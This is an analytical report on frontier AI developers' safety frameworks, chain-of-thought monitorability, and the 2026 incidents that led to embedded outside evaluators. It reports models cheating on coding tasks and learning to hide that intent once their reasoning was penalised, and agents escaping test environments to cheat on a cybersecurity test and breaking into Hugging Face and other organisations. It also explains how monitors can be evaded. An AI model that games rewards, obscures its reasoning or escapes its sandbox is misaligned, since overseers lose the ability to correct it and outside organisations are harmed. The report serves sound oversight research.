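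Anthropic replaced the old system with one that separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. It also promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. Anthropic said at the time that its models didn't yet require that review.

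Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to revise it and warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers made no similar ones, so in that sense Anthropic followed its own rules. But the blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. Their complaint is understandable, because a pledge to pause is useful only if it still holds when pausing would hurt the developer.

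Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's extensive public explanation with revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind that weakened commitments without clear justification. But Anthropic focused its explanation on the pledge. It did not mention that it had stopped promising to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document.

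### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI loosened its requirements in a different way. In version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, the company reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. It set several conditions. OpenAI must:

- rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
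- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim

The argument for the clause is about marginal risk, the risk OpenAI's model adds to what already exists. If a criminal can get the same help from an unprotected model elsewhere, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than they used to but still inconvenience legitimate users.

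Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. One problem is that the most careless company can end up setting the standard. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI and two other developers at 8, and a fourth company released a dangerous model at 3. If all three careful developers had this clause, each could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the fourth. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

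The argument is also stronger for misuse than for accidents. A criminal can switch from a well-protected model to an unprotected one. But if the danger is that OpenAI's own model will attack computer systems without being asked to, a careless rival doesn't make OpenAI's safeguards less valuable. The clause covers the safeguards for a whole area of capability and doesn't distinguish between the two.

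Zhu counts the clause as an announced weakening because OpenAI listed it in the changelog. OpenAI also described it in the blog post introducing the new version. But the changelog omitted a new footnote to the same document. Under that footnote, a model adapted from one below the "High" level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a similar provision that lets it consider risk relative to competitors when deciding whether to release a model. All three leading developers now have frameworks that depend partly on their rivals. In Granovetter's model, a group like this can quickly abandon a practice after one member drops it.

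### Revisions after July 2026

The newest frameworks in Zhu's collection date from July 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that OpenAI's Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, but it still linked to the April 2025 post about the framework, so OpenAI seems not to have made the update first. OpenAI also used the announcement to discuss the safeguards that critical capabilities require, so it may have settled them outside the framework. That is quicker than revising the whole document, but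 it makes it harder for outsiders to compare the old rules with the new ones.

Commitments are also spreading across more documents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new legal requirements, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Anthropic has a similar compliance document with a changelog covering four versions. When Zhu collected the files, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions from the site that hosted them, so readers couldn't check the changelog against them.

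Anthropic has handled its Roadmap better. One of the original goals was to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. By 1 January 2027, the method had to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had completed the goal on 6 October 2026, a judgement it made itself. It removed the goal from the Roadmap on 19 October but kept the original wording and target date in a public archive, where anyone can check them.

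The Roadmap has also gained at least one goal. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on how quickly AI development should proceed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### First drafts or a retreat?

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments and now works at Anthropic, argues that early frameworks are first drafts that companies should publish soon and revise fast. Nobody yet knows how to measure dangerous capabilities well, and if companies waited until someone did, dangerous models might arrive before any commitments. On this view, frequent revision is healthy, and companies would promise very little if they could never correct mistakes in their commitments.

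Anthropic's experience partly supports this, since its first policy, though flawed, seems to have done some good. Anthropic says that the policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous requests, and that it put its stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025 at reasonable cost. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's release. Anthropic has also revised its policy quickly, changing version 3.0 four times in under five months, while OpenAI took sixteen months to replace the first version of its framework.

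Critics see a retreat, arguing that promises about dangerous models were easy to make in 2023, when such models were some way off, and that companies loosened them as they became harder to keep. Anthropic said it restructured its policy "before we reach these higher levels". That could be sensible foresight, since it is better to admit that a promise is unworkable before breaking it, but a company that never intended to keep its promise in full would do the same.

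Both accounts fit the frequent revisions and the fact that the earliest promises were often the most ambitious, so a better test is what replaces a weakened commitment. A company that has learned that a rule doesn't work should look for another way to control the same risk. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in a measure of computing power, or after six months of other improvements. It now issues Risk Reports on a regular schedule. A regular schedule could miss a sudden jump in capabilities between reports, but it's easier for outsiders to check, so it may well be an improvement.

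Other replacements look worse because they remove numbers. Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that could substantially speed up AI progress from its 2020 to 2024 rate, for example by a factor of two. In version 3.0 it removed the factor and the dates, and said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. xAI had tied the release of a model to a dishonesty rate below one half on a particular benchmark. In June 2026 it replaced that number with general criteria for acceptable risk. If the problem with thresholds is ambiguity, removing the numbers makes it worse. If the old numbers were poor, we would expect the companies to explain why and propose better ones.

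The direction of the changes is also evidence, though weaker. People who write a first draft under great uncertainty will probably make some rules too strict and others too lax, so learning should lead them to loosen some and tighten others. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments loosened them. Learning could still explain this if the first drafts were unusually ambitious, or if companies corrected the lax parts by adding new commitments instead of tightening old ones. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to weigh the additions by how much they constrain the company, which Zhu didn't attempt.

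Developers' conduct matters as well as their written commitments. Months after dropping its pause pledge, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next models from November 2026 to January 2027 as a precaution, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. But without a pledge, its rivals and the public can't count on it to do so again.

Anthropic's explanation can also be tested in future, because it blamed part of the change on slow government action and on safeguards that no company could provide alone. It kept the more demanding measures as recommendations for the industry. If governments or enough rivals adopt those measures and Anthropic then makes them commitments again, that would be good evidence that it meant what it said. Keeping its commitments loose after the obstacles disappear would suggest the critics were right.

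## What became of the proposal to keep models' reasoning readable?

Frontier models now usually write out their reasoning before they answer. A person or another AI model can read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of cheating or sabotage. Monitorability is how well such a reader can tell what the model is doing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), asked developers to measure monitorability and consider it when they build and release models. What companies did with this one modest request is easier to trace than what they did with the dozens of commitments in a safety framework.

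### Why written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour

Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. One is that models can't do some tasks without it. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information moves in one direction through a fixed number of layers, so a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again.

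In a simplified transformer with *L* layers, each of which does one step, a calculation of *n* sequential steps has to pass through the written text at least ⌈*n*/*L*⌉ − 1 times, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers and 1,000 steps, that is nine times. Real models are more complicated, but a harmful plan that takes long reasoning should leave some trace in the text. A reader may not understand that trace, though, and it may not include the incriminating part.

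The other reason is that models learn from human writing and tend to reason in ordinary language even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. This habit can change, though, so an innocent-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of safety on a task the model could do without writing anything.

### Why punishing bad reasoning can backfire

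Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and a grader rewards the better attempts. If the grader sees only the answer, it doesn't reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent.

Suppose cheating on a coding task earns 10 points and an honest attempt earns 6 on average. The developer notices that the model's chain of thought reveals the cheating, so it has the grader read the reasoning and deduct 5 points whenever it reveals cheating. Open cheating now earns 5 points, less than an honest attempt, but hidden cheating still earns 10. Training will tend to favour hidden cheating, and the developer will lose its evidence of the problem.

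OpenAI researchers reported this effect in March 2025. They first showed that one model could catch another cheating on coding tasks by reading its reasoning, and that this could work much better than monitoring its actions alone. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, a small amount of training improved the models' behaviour. With more training, the models still cheated, but their reasoning no longer showed an intent to cheat. Penalising bad reasoning can therefore improve behaviour, but a developer that does this can no longer tell from the reasoning whether behaviour has improved.

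### What the position paper asked for

Korbak and colleagues published their paper in July 2025 and made three requests. Developers should:

- develop good evaluations of monitorability
- publish the results in system cards once credible evaluations exist, along with the methods and limitations
- use the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model

The 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, as well as people from the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and universities. They signed as individuals, so their signatures didn't bind their employers.

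It helped that the proposal required almost no changes from developers in 2025. They were already training models mainly on results, so for the most part they only had to preserve readability they had got by accident. Readable reasoning is also useful to people who aren't worried about catastrophe, because it shows when a test is broken or a model has misunderstood its task.

The wording also left room for disagreement. Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to "consider" monitorability alongside other factors. In one of their examples, a company goes back to an earlier version of a model because monitorability fell during training. In another, a company accepts a small loss of monitorability because supervising the reasoning made the model much safer. They also warned that firm commitments to protect the chain of thought in its current form might rule out better safety methods. A developer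 could therefore make its models less monitorable and still follow the paper's recommendations, provided it had weighed the loss and reported it.

They also made no recommendation on whether users should see the chain of thought. Users might spot problems in it, but a company that publishes its model's reasoning has an incentive to train the model to make that reasoning look respectable.

### From the paper to published tests

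In 2025 developers differed in how much they said about their training. OpenAI told METR, for its evaluation of GPT-5, that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide or obscure misaligned reasoning. That claim is narrower than saying no grader ever saw the reasoning. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic discussed at length whether the model's reasoning was faithful, but didn't say whether it had trained against that reasoning. After outsiders pointed out the gap, Anthropic clarified this in its card for Claude Haiku 4.5, but it seems to have left the subject out of the card for Claude Opus 4.5. Google DeepMind and xAI had made no such statement when those outsiders compared the companies that autumn.

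OpenAI published the first large set of tests on 18 December, in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Its 13 evaluations, across 24 environments, are of three kinds. In some, the researchers changed a task, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could detect from the reasoning that the change had affected the answer. In others, human experts listed the possible routes to a solution, and the monitor had to identify which one the model had taken. The rest tested whether a monitor could predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model had cheated.

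The main score, g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

Monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned longer were usually easier to monitor. OpenAI also checked two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found no material loss of monitorability, though it said much larger runs might differ. Monitors did very badly on one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

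The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (January 2026) recommended four industry norms for keeping models' reasoning readable. It said developers should create and publish monitorability evaluations and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. "All else equal", they should also prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice", and prefer designs that need written reasoning for long calculations until researchers have other ways to get similar insight.

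The Forum's brief was more specific about training and design than the position paper, but weaker on publication, since developers need only report results "as appropriate". Because the Forum also said that other considerations could override its recommendations, a company could follow the brief without giving up anything it wanted to do. Its example of such a consideration, like the position paper's, was supervising a model's reasoning to make it safer.

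### Graders that saw the reasoning by mistake

Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two other cases. A separate error affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's chain of thought had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this.

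Redwood Research guesses that someone could have found the larger error in a few hours by looking at 100 random examples of what the grader saw. If 8 per cent of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 will contain about eight of them, with about a 1 in 4,000 chance (0.92<sup>100</sup>) of containing none. The same check would have a 99 per cent chance of missing an error that affects 0.01 per cent of samples. Redwood Research estimates that a fairly reliable system for catching such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

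In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly not showing models' chain of thought to the graders that score their training attempts. OpenAI then built a tool to detect when graders had been given the chain of thought. It ran the tool on past training and found that this had happened in part of the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of the training attempts.

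OpenAI argued that this probably did little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores the graders gave, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. The measure of monitorability came from *Monitoring Monitorability*, the research paper behind the December evaluations.

Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed. The reviewers said the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern they would otherwise have had about deploying the models. They still worried about rare events. If a model mentioned harmful goals in one attempt in a thousand and lost points for it, training might teach it to stop mentioning them while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. They thought this unlikely, but to rule it out they would need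 to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI does, which is a commercial secret. OpenAI added answers to their most important questions before publishing, but the reviewers said the evidence still would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

These lapses probably did limited damage, and both companies chose to reveal them. They matter more because they suggest that a company could break a promise not to train against the reasoning without knowing it. Both companies trained several models before noticing the problem.

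### The 2026 audit

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. The July version of the audit called for outside access to the chain of thought and for four indicators. The November version counts that access as a fifth indicator and adds details of the model's basic design.

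| Indicator | What it should show | What the developers disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access and design details | Whether the model still needs written reasoning for hard tasks | Partial for all three; limited sharing with selected outsiders |
| Naturalness | Whether people can read the reasoning | Partial for all three; only Google DeepMind uses the measure the audit recommends |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text matches how the model reached its answer | Partial for all three; Anthropic and OpenAI report different tests, Google DeepMind mostly covers it in separate research |
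| Detection | How much harmful behaviour a monitor misses | Partial for all three, with no common test |
| Uplift | How much the reasoning helps a monitor that can already see the actions | Full for all three, though with different tasks and measures |

OpenAI was the first to report uplift with a new model, in its March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the other two developers now report it too. They adopted the measure quickly, given that no law requires it. Davies and Bearman say that at least one developer has reported every indicator, but their own ratings show that four of the five have been reported only in part.

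The audit doesn't directly cover whether a developer trains against the reasoning. Davies and Bearman scored 21 candidate indicators from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria. Training pressure on the chain of thought got 5 for how informative it would be, but 1 for whether outsiders could verify it and 2 on each of the other three criteria. Its total of 12 out of 25 was too low for selection. The scores are the researchers' own judgement, but the low score here is hard to dispute after the lapses at Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer could report all five selected indicators in full without disclosing how it treats the reasoning in training.

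The newest system cards contain worse news than those of 2025. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than its earlier models, but released it anyway. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, even though its models' results on its measure of unfaithful reasoning have been improving.

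Readable reasoning doesn't always help the monitor either. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation in which the UK's AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model review records of another's violations. The reviewer missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records, so this may be an unusual case. But it shows why developers should report uplift instead of assuming it is positive.

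### The monitorability tax

OpenAI noticed in its December evaluations that a developer can often choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be nearly as capable and easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power per answer. OpenAI calls this sacrifice a "monitorability tax."

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo use the term more broadly, to mean everything a developer gives up to keep its models monitorable. They worry about designs in which a model does more of its reasoning internally, as numbers no person can read. Such a design might do the same work for less money.

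If switching to an unreadable design cut costs by 2 per cent, a developer might well keep the readable one for its own convenience, because readable reasoning also helps engineers find faults. If switching cut costs by 40 per cent, a company that didn't switch would have to charge more than its rivals or earn less. All the developers might prefer that nobody switched, but each would have a strong reason to switch first, or at least to follow quickly. In Granovetter's threshold model, the greater the extra cost of the readable design, the more rivals each company needs to see keeping it before it will do the same.

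Developers would find it harder to give up a gain in capability than a cost saving. A company can absorb a higher electricity bill for a while, but it can't easily sell a model that fails at tasks its competitors' models can do. The Frontier Model Forum's brief illustrates its advice with a change that would make a model slightly more capable and its reasoning much less legible. Most developers could turn that down. The brief has no example of a large gain in capability for a modest loss of legibility, which is the choice developers are most likely to disagree about.

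The tax can also rise without anyone adopting a new design. Larger models do more computation for each token they write, so more of their reasoning can happen without being written down. A developer that just keeps scaling up may have to give up more each year to keep its models equally monitorable.

Delaney and colleagues think the remedy should depend on the size of the tax, and could range from voluntary agreements between companies to national policy and international agreements. In every case, they want developers to publish monitorability results, governments to prepare ways of verifying compliance, and outside researchers to look for ways to monitor the next generation of designs in case the current ones disappear.

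### A rule about methods or a rule about outcomes?

People who want to keep models monitorable disagree about what a company should promise. It could promise to avoid certain methods, such as training against the chain of thought or building models that reason in an unreadable internal form, often called neuralese. Or it could promise that someone will be able to monitor its models, without specifying how.

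In the 2026 forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one participant proposed an outcome rule. Before using a model internally, a developer would test whether it could carry out difficult sabotage without a monitor catching it. The developer would have to make a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability, and the monitor could use any technique the developer uses in practice. If the model succeeded, the developer would have to improve its monitoring or undo whatever had made the model harder to monitor.

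This rule is attractive because it targets what people care about. Someone who thinks that supervising the reasoning makes models safer, or that researchers will soon be able to read neuralese, can prove it by passing the test, while a skeptic can agree to the same rule and expect the company to fail.

An outcome rule also covers cases where a company follows every rule about methods but still ends up with a model that is hard to monitor. Redwood Research points out that training on a model's answers can also change its reasoning, and that a new model can inherit unreliable reasoning from an older one whose outputs it learned from. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that reinforcement learning sometimes made models more monitorable, but that this depended strongly on the training data and that better reasoning performance didn't bring better monitorability.

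A second participant replied that an outcome rule takes effect at a bad time, because when the company runs the test, it has already spent heavily on the model and its staff want to release it. They will then argue about whether they tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, or whether a patched monitor is good enough. Retraining the model may be the only complete fix, so the company will be tempted to settle for a partial one. Anthropic found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

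The same participant argued that tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone has thought of, while people who read a chain of thought can also notice things they weren't looking for. The evidence could also arrive too late, because a new design might at first be no harder to monitor than the old one and then become harder to monitor with each generation, until the company depended on it too much to go back. The first participant answered that staff can more easily get a design dropped once they have evidence that it does harm. Such evidence does help persuade colleagues, but it may not exist until after the expensive training run.

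The case for a rule about design seems stronger than for one about training, because a qualified outsider could check a design before training starts. A ban on training against the reasoning is harder to check, since it covers thousands of training tasks that many teams may have written separately. In September 2026, Redwood Research proposed that companies report externally verified facts about how their designs affect monitorability. One such fact would be the length of the longest calculation a model can do without a readable intermediate step, which is *L* in the simplified transformer above.

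The two kinds of rule can also work together. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Shah and Dragan of Google DeepMind argue that developers should keep transparent designs unless they can show that a departure doesn't reduce monitorability. The participants in the forum discussion would still disagree about what evidence is good enough, but a doubtful result would count against the new design.

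### Easy to endorse, hard to verify

Disclosure has done fairly well on the tests for a norm given at the start. The three leading developers report on monitorability and have continued to when the results were bad, and the decline OpenAI reported drew public criticism and questions from a US senator. Preserving monitorability looks more like a shared preference than a norm. Davies and Bearman conclude from OpenAI's decision to release the model that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve it.

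Agreement came quickly because nobody had to say in advance how much capability or money they would give up. That vagueness now makes it hard to show that a developer has broken the norm, because one that accepts a large loss of monitorability can say it considered the matter and all else wasn't equal.

Davies and Bearman want evaluators who work inside the companies, or an independent verification organisation, to repeat their audit with much deeper access. An auditor with access to the graders' inputs could also sample 100 training episodes, as Redwood Research suggested for Anthropic. That would take a few hours and catch a large lapse, but it would expose training details that developers consider among their most sensitive secrets.

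## Did the incidents of 2026 change what developers accept?

Before the summer of 2026, developers rarely let outside evaluators work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluators tested models remotely and couldn't see the systems in which developers trained and used them. It then emerged that AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into other organisations' computer systems. By December, Anthropic had given six METR researchers access close to that of its own risk assessors, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside organisations.

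The break-ins probably sped up the change in what developers accept. But several other pressures built up in the same months, and OpenAI, which had the most serious incident, has so far opened up less than its rival.

### The break-ins

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had also reached the internet from supposedly sealed tests and entered the systems of real organisations. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) added that two outside partners had seen models go beyond the intended limits of a test. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement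 with four firms* describes later admissions, including the hacking of an Australian government website. In November California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleged that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control".

### Pauses and promises

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter on pacing the automation of AI research, also dates from July. In August the companies began to pause some of their own work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause on training and other work with its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

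Anthropic had removed its written pause pledge six months before it paused in August, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought OpenAI had weakened or dropped its pledge too. So a company can pause without having promised to. But the August pauses were partial and lasted only weeks, and the companies decided when to restart. The old pledges were meant for a harder case, in which a company lacks the protection a dangerous model needs and may have to wait a long time while its rivals continue. A short pause after a public embarrassment is weak evidence of what a company would do in that case.

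On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower development of advanced models and committed Anthropic to hosting embedded outside evaluators, whatever other companies did. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same day to follow and spoke of "employee-like access", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of these principles gives the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish them.

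The White House accord followed on 29 September. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes its pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". This pledge is also weaker than Altman's promise, because an auditor can be external and independent without having close to an employee's access.

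### What embedding an evaluator involves

An embedded evaluator usually works in the developer's offices and can examine its internal systems, read unpublished documents and talk to its staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators the same access that the developer's own staff get for similar work. If the developer refuses a request, it should give the evaluator a specific reason.

This access matters most for risks that arise before release. Suppose a developer uses a second model to watch its internal agents. A remote tester can't easily find out whether this monitor would notice an agent copying files it shouldn't, or whether anyone reads the alerts. An embedded evaluator can try to evade the monitor and then see what the staff do.

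METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face break-in. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI for three weeks and also found new vulnerabilities. METR published the results of the OpenAI exercise on 22 October.

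The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had too little access. They originally had two days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and two later visits brought the total to six days. They couldn't question the model involved or directly inspect data from the relevant infrastructure. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or hard to understand.

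Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information from a report, but it could not remove findings just because it disliked them. The evaluator would tell readers whether the missing material affected the conclusions. A senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board. Eventually, the worst cases would also go to a government body.

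Companies have reasons to hesitate before letting in outside evaluators. Evaluators may accidentally see trade secrets, their findings could lead to lawsuits, and staff have to spend time helping them. Thieves can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Developers can reduce these risks by vetting evaluators, keeping the work on company computers and making evaluators wait before they join a competitor. Nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses already accept inspectors on site, but the law requires them to.

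### Small organisations with powerful hosts

Most of the evaluators are much smaller than the companies they examine. METR, a non-profit, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). In August it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people.

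Evaluators can have reasons besides payment to please the companies whose models they test. METR says it doesn't take payment from the companies for its evaluations, but acknowledges an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them because they give it access to unreleased models and free computing time. A company can punish an evaluator for an unwelcome report by inviting a different one next time.

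The consulting firm Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. In mid-September Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter described by Tom's Guide, several evaluators objected to embedding anyone with major business ties to the company being assessed. Anthropic acknowledged there was no settled system for funding this work and said the money should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments.

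*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed such a pool a year before the break-ins. Each large developer might pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company investing $100 billion would contribute $50 million. The contribution is small enough for the measure to count as incremental, but developers could no longer pick a friendly assessor, and they may value that more than the money.

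### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in the week of the White House accord. Korbak and Balesni were the first two names on the 2025 position paper on monitorability, and both had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. By his account, the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations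 and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang thought the dismissals would teach the remaining staff to keep quiet.

OpenAI gives a very different account. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers mentioned in their public letter. They also denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said they were still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

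OpenAI's statement doesn't describe what the three researchers did, and the researchers have an interest in defending their own account, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both sides could also be sincere, because an employee who briefs outside investigators constantly has to judge how much to share, and the company may consider something a breach that the employee thought was part of the job.

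In either case, the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This account is second-hand, but employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and embedding depends heavily on what they say.

### The agreements in place by December

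OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names the company's four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. By December Anthropic had also made its agreement with METR, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The table compares that agreement with the two OpenAI agreements that have the most detailed published terms. Those terms come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

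| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six researchers | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment |
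| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Free discussion only with staff OpenAI has approved | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| What the company can remove from reports | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | Trade secrets and other non-public information; results on internal-only models stay unpublished |
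| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | The nature of any removals, and whether it thinks they were justified | How removals affect its conclusions | What it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

Anthropic's terms are closer to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. The list of information Anthropic can remove is short, and METR can examine the company's practices as well as its models. To ensure independence, evaluators can't own shares in the company or take its money, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

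OpenAI's agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce, which signed one, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages. When an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell the company before any substantive conversation. This rule will probably deter employees from reporting anything embarrassing.

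Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the company from rumours, and Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But an evaluator that hears of a problem may not be able to prove it without documents the company controls.

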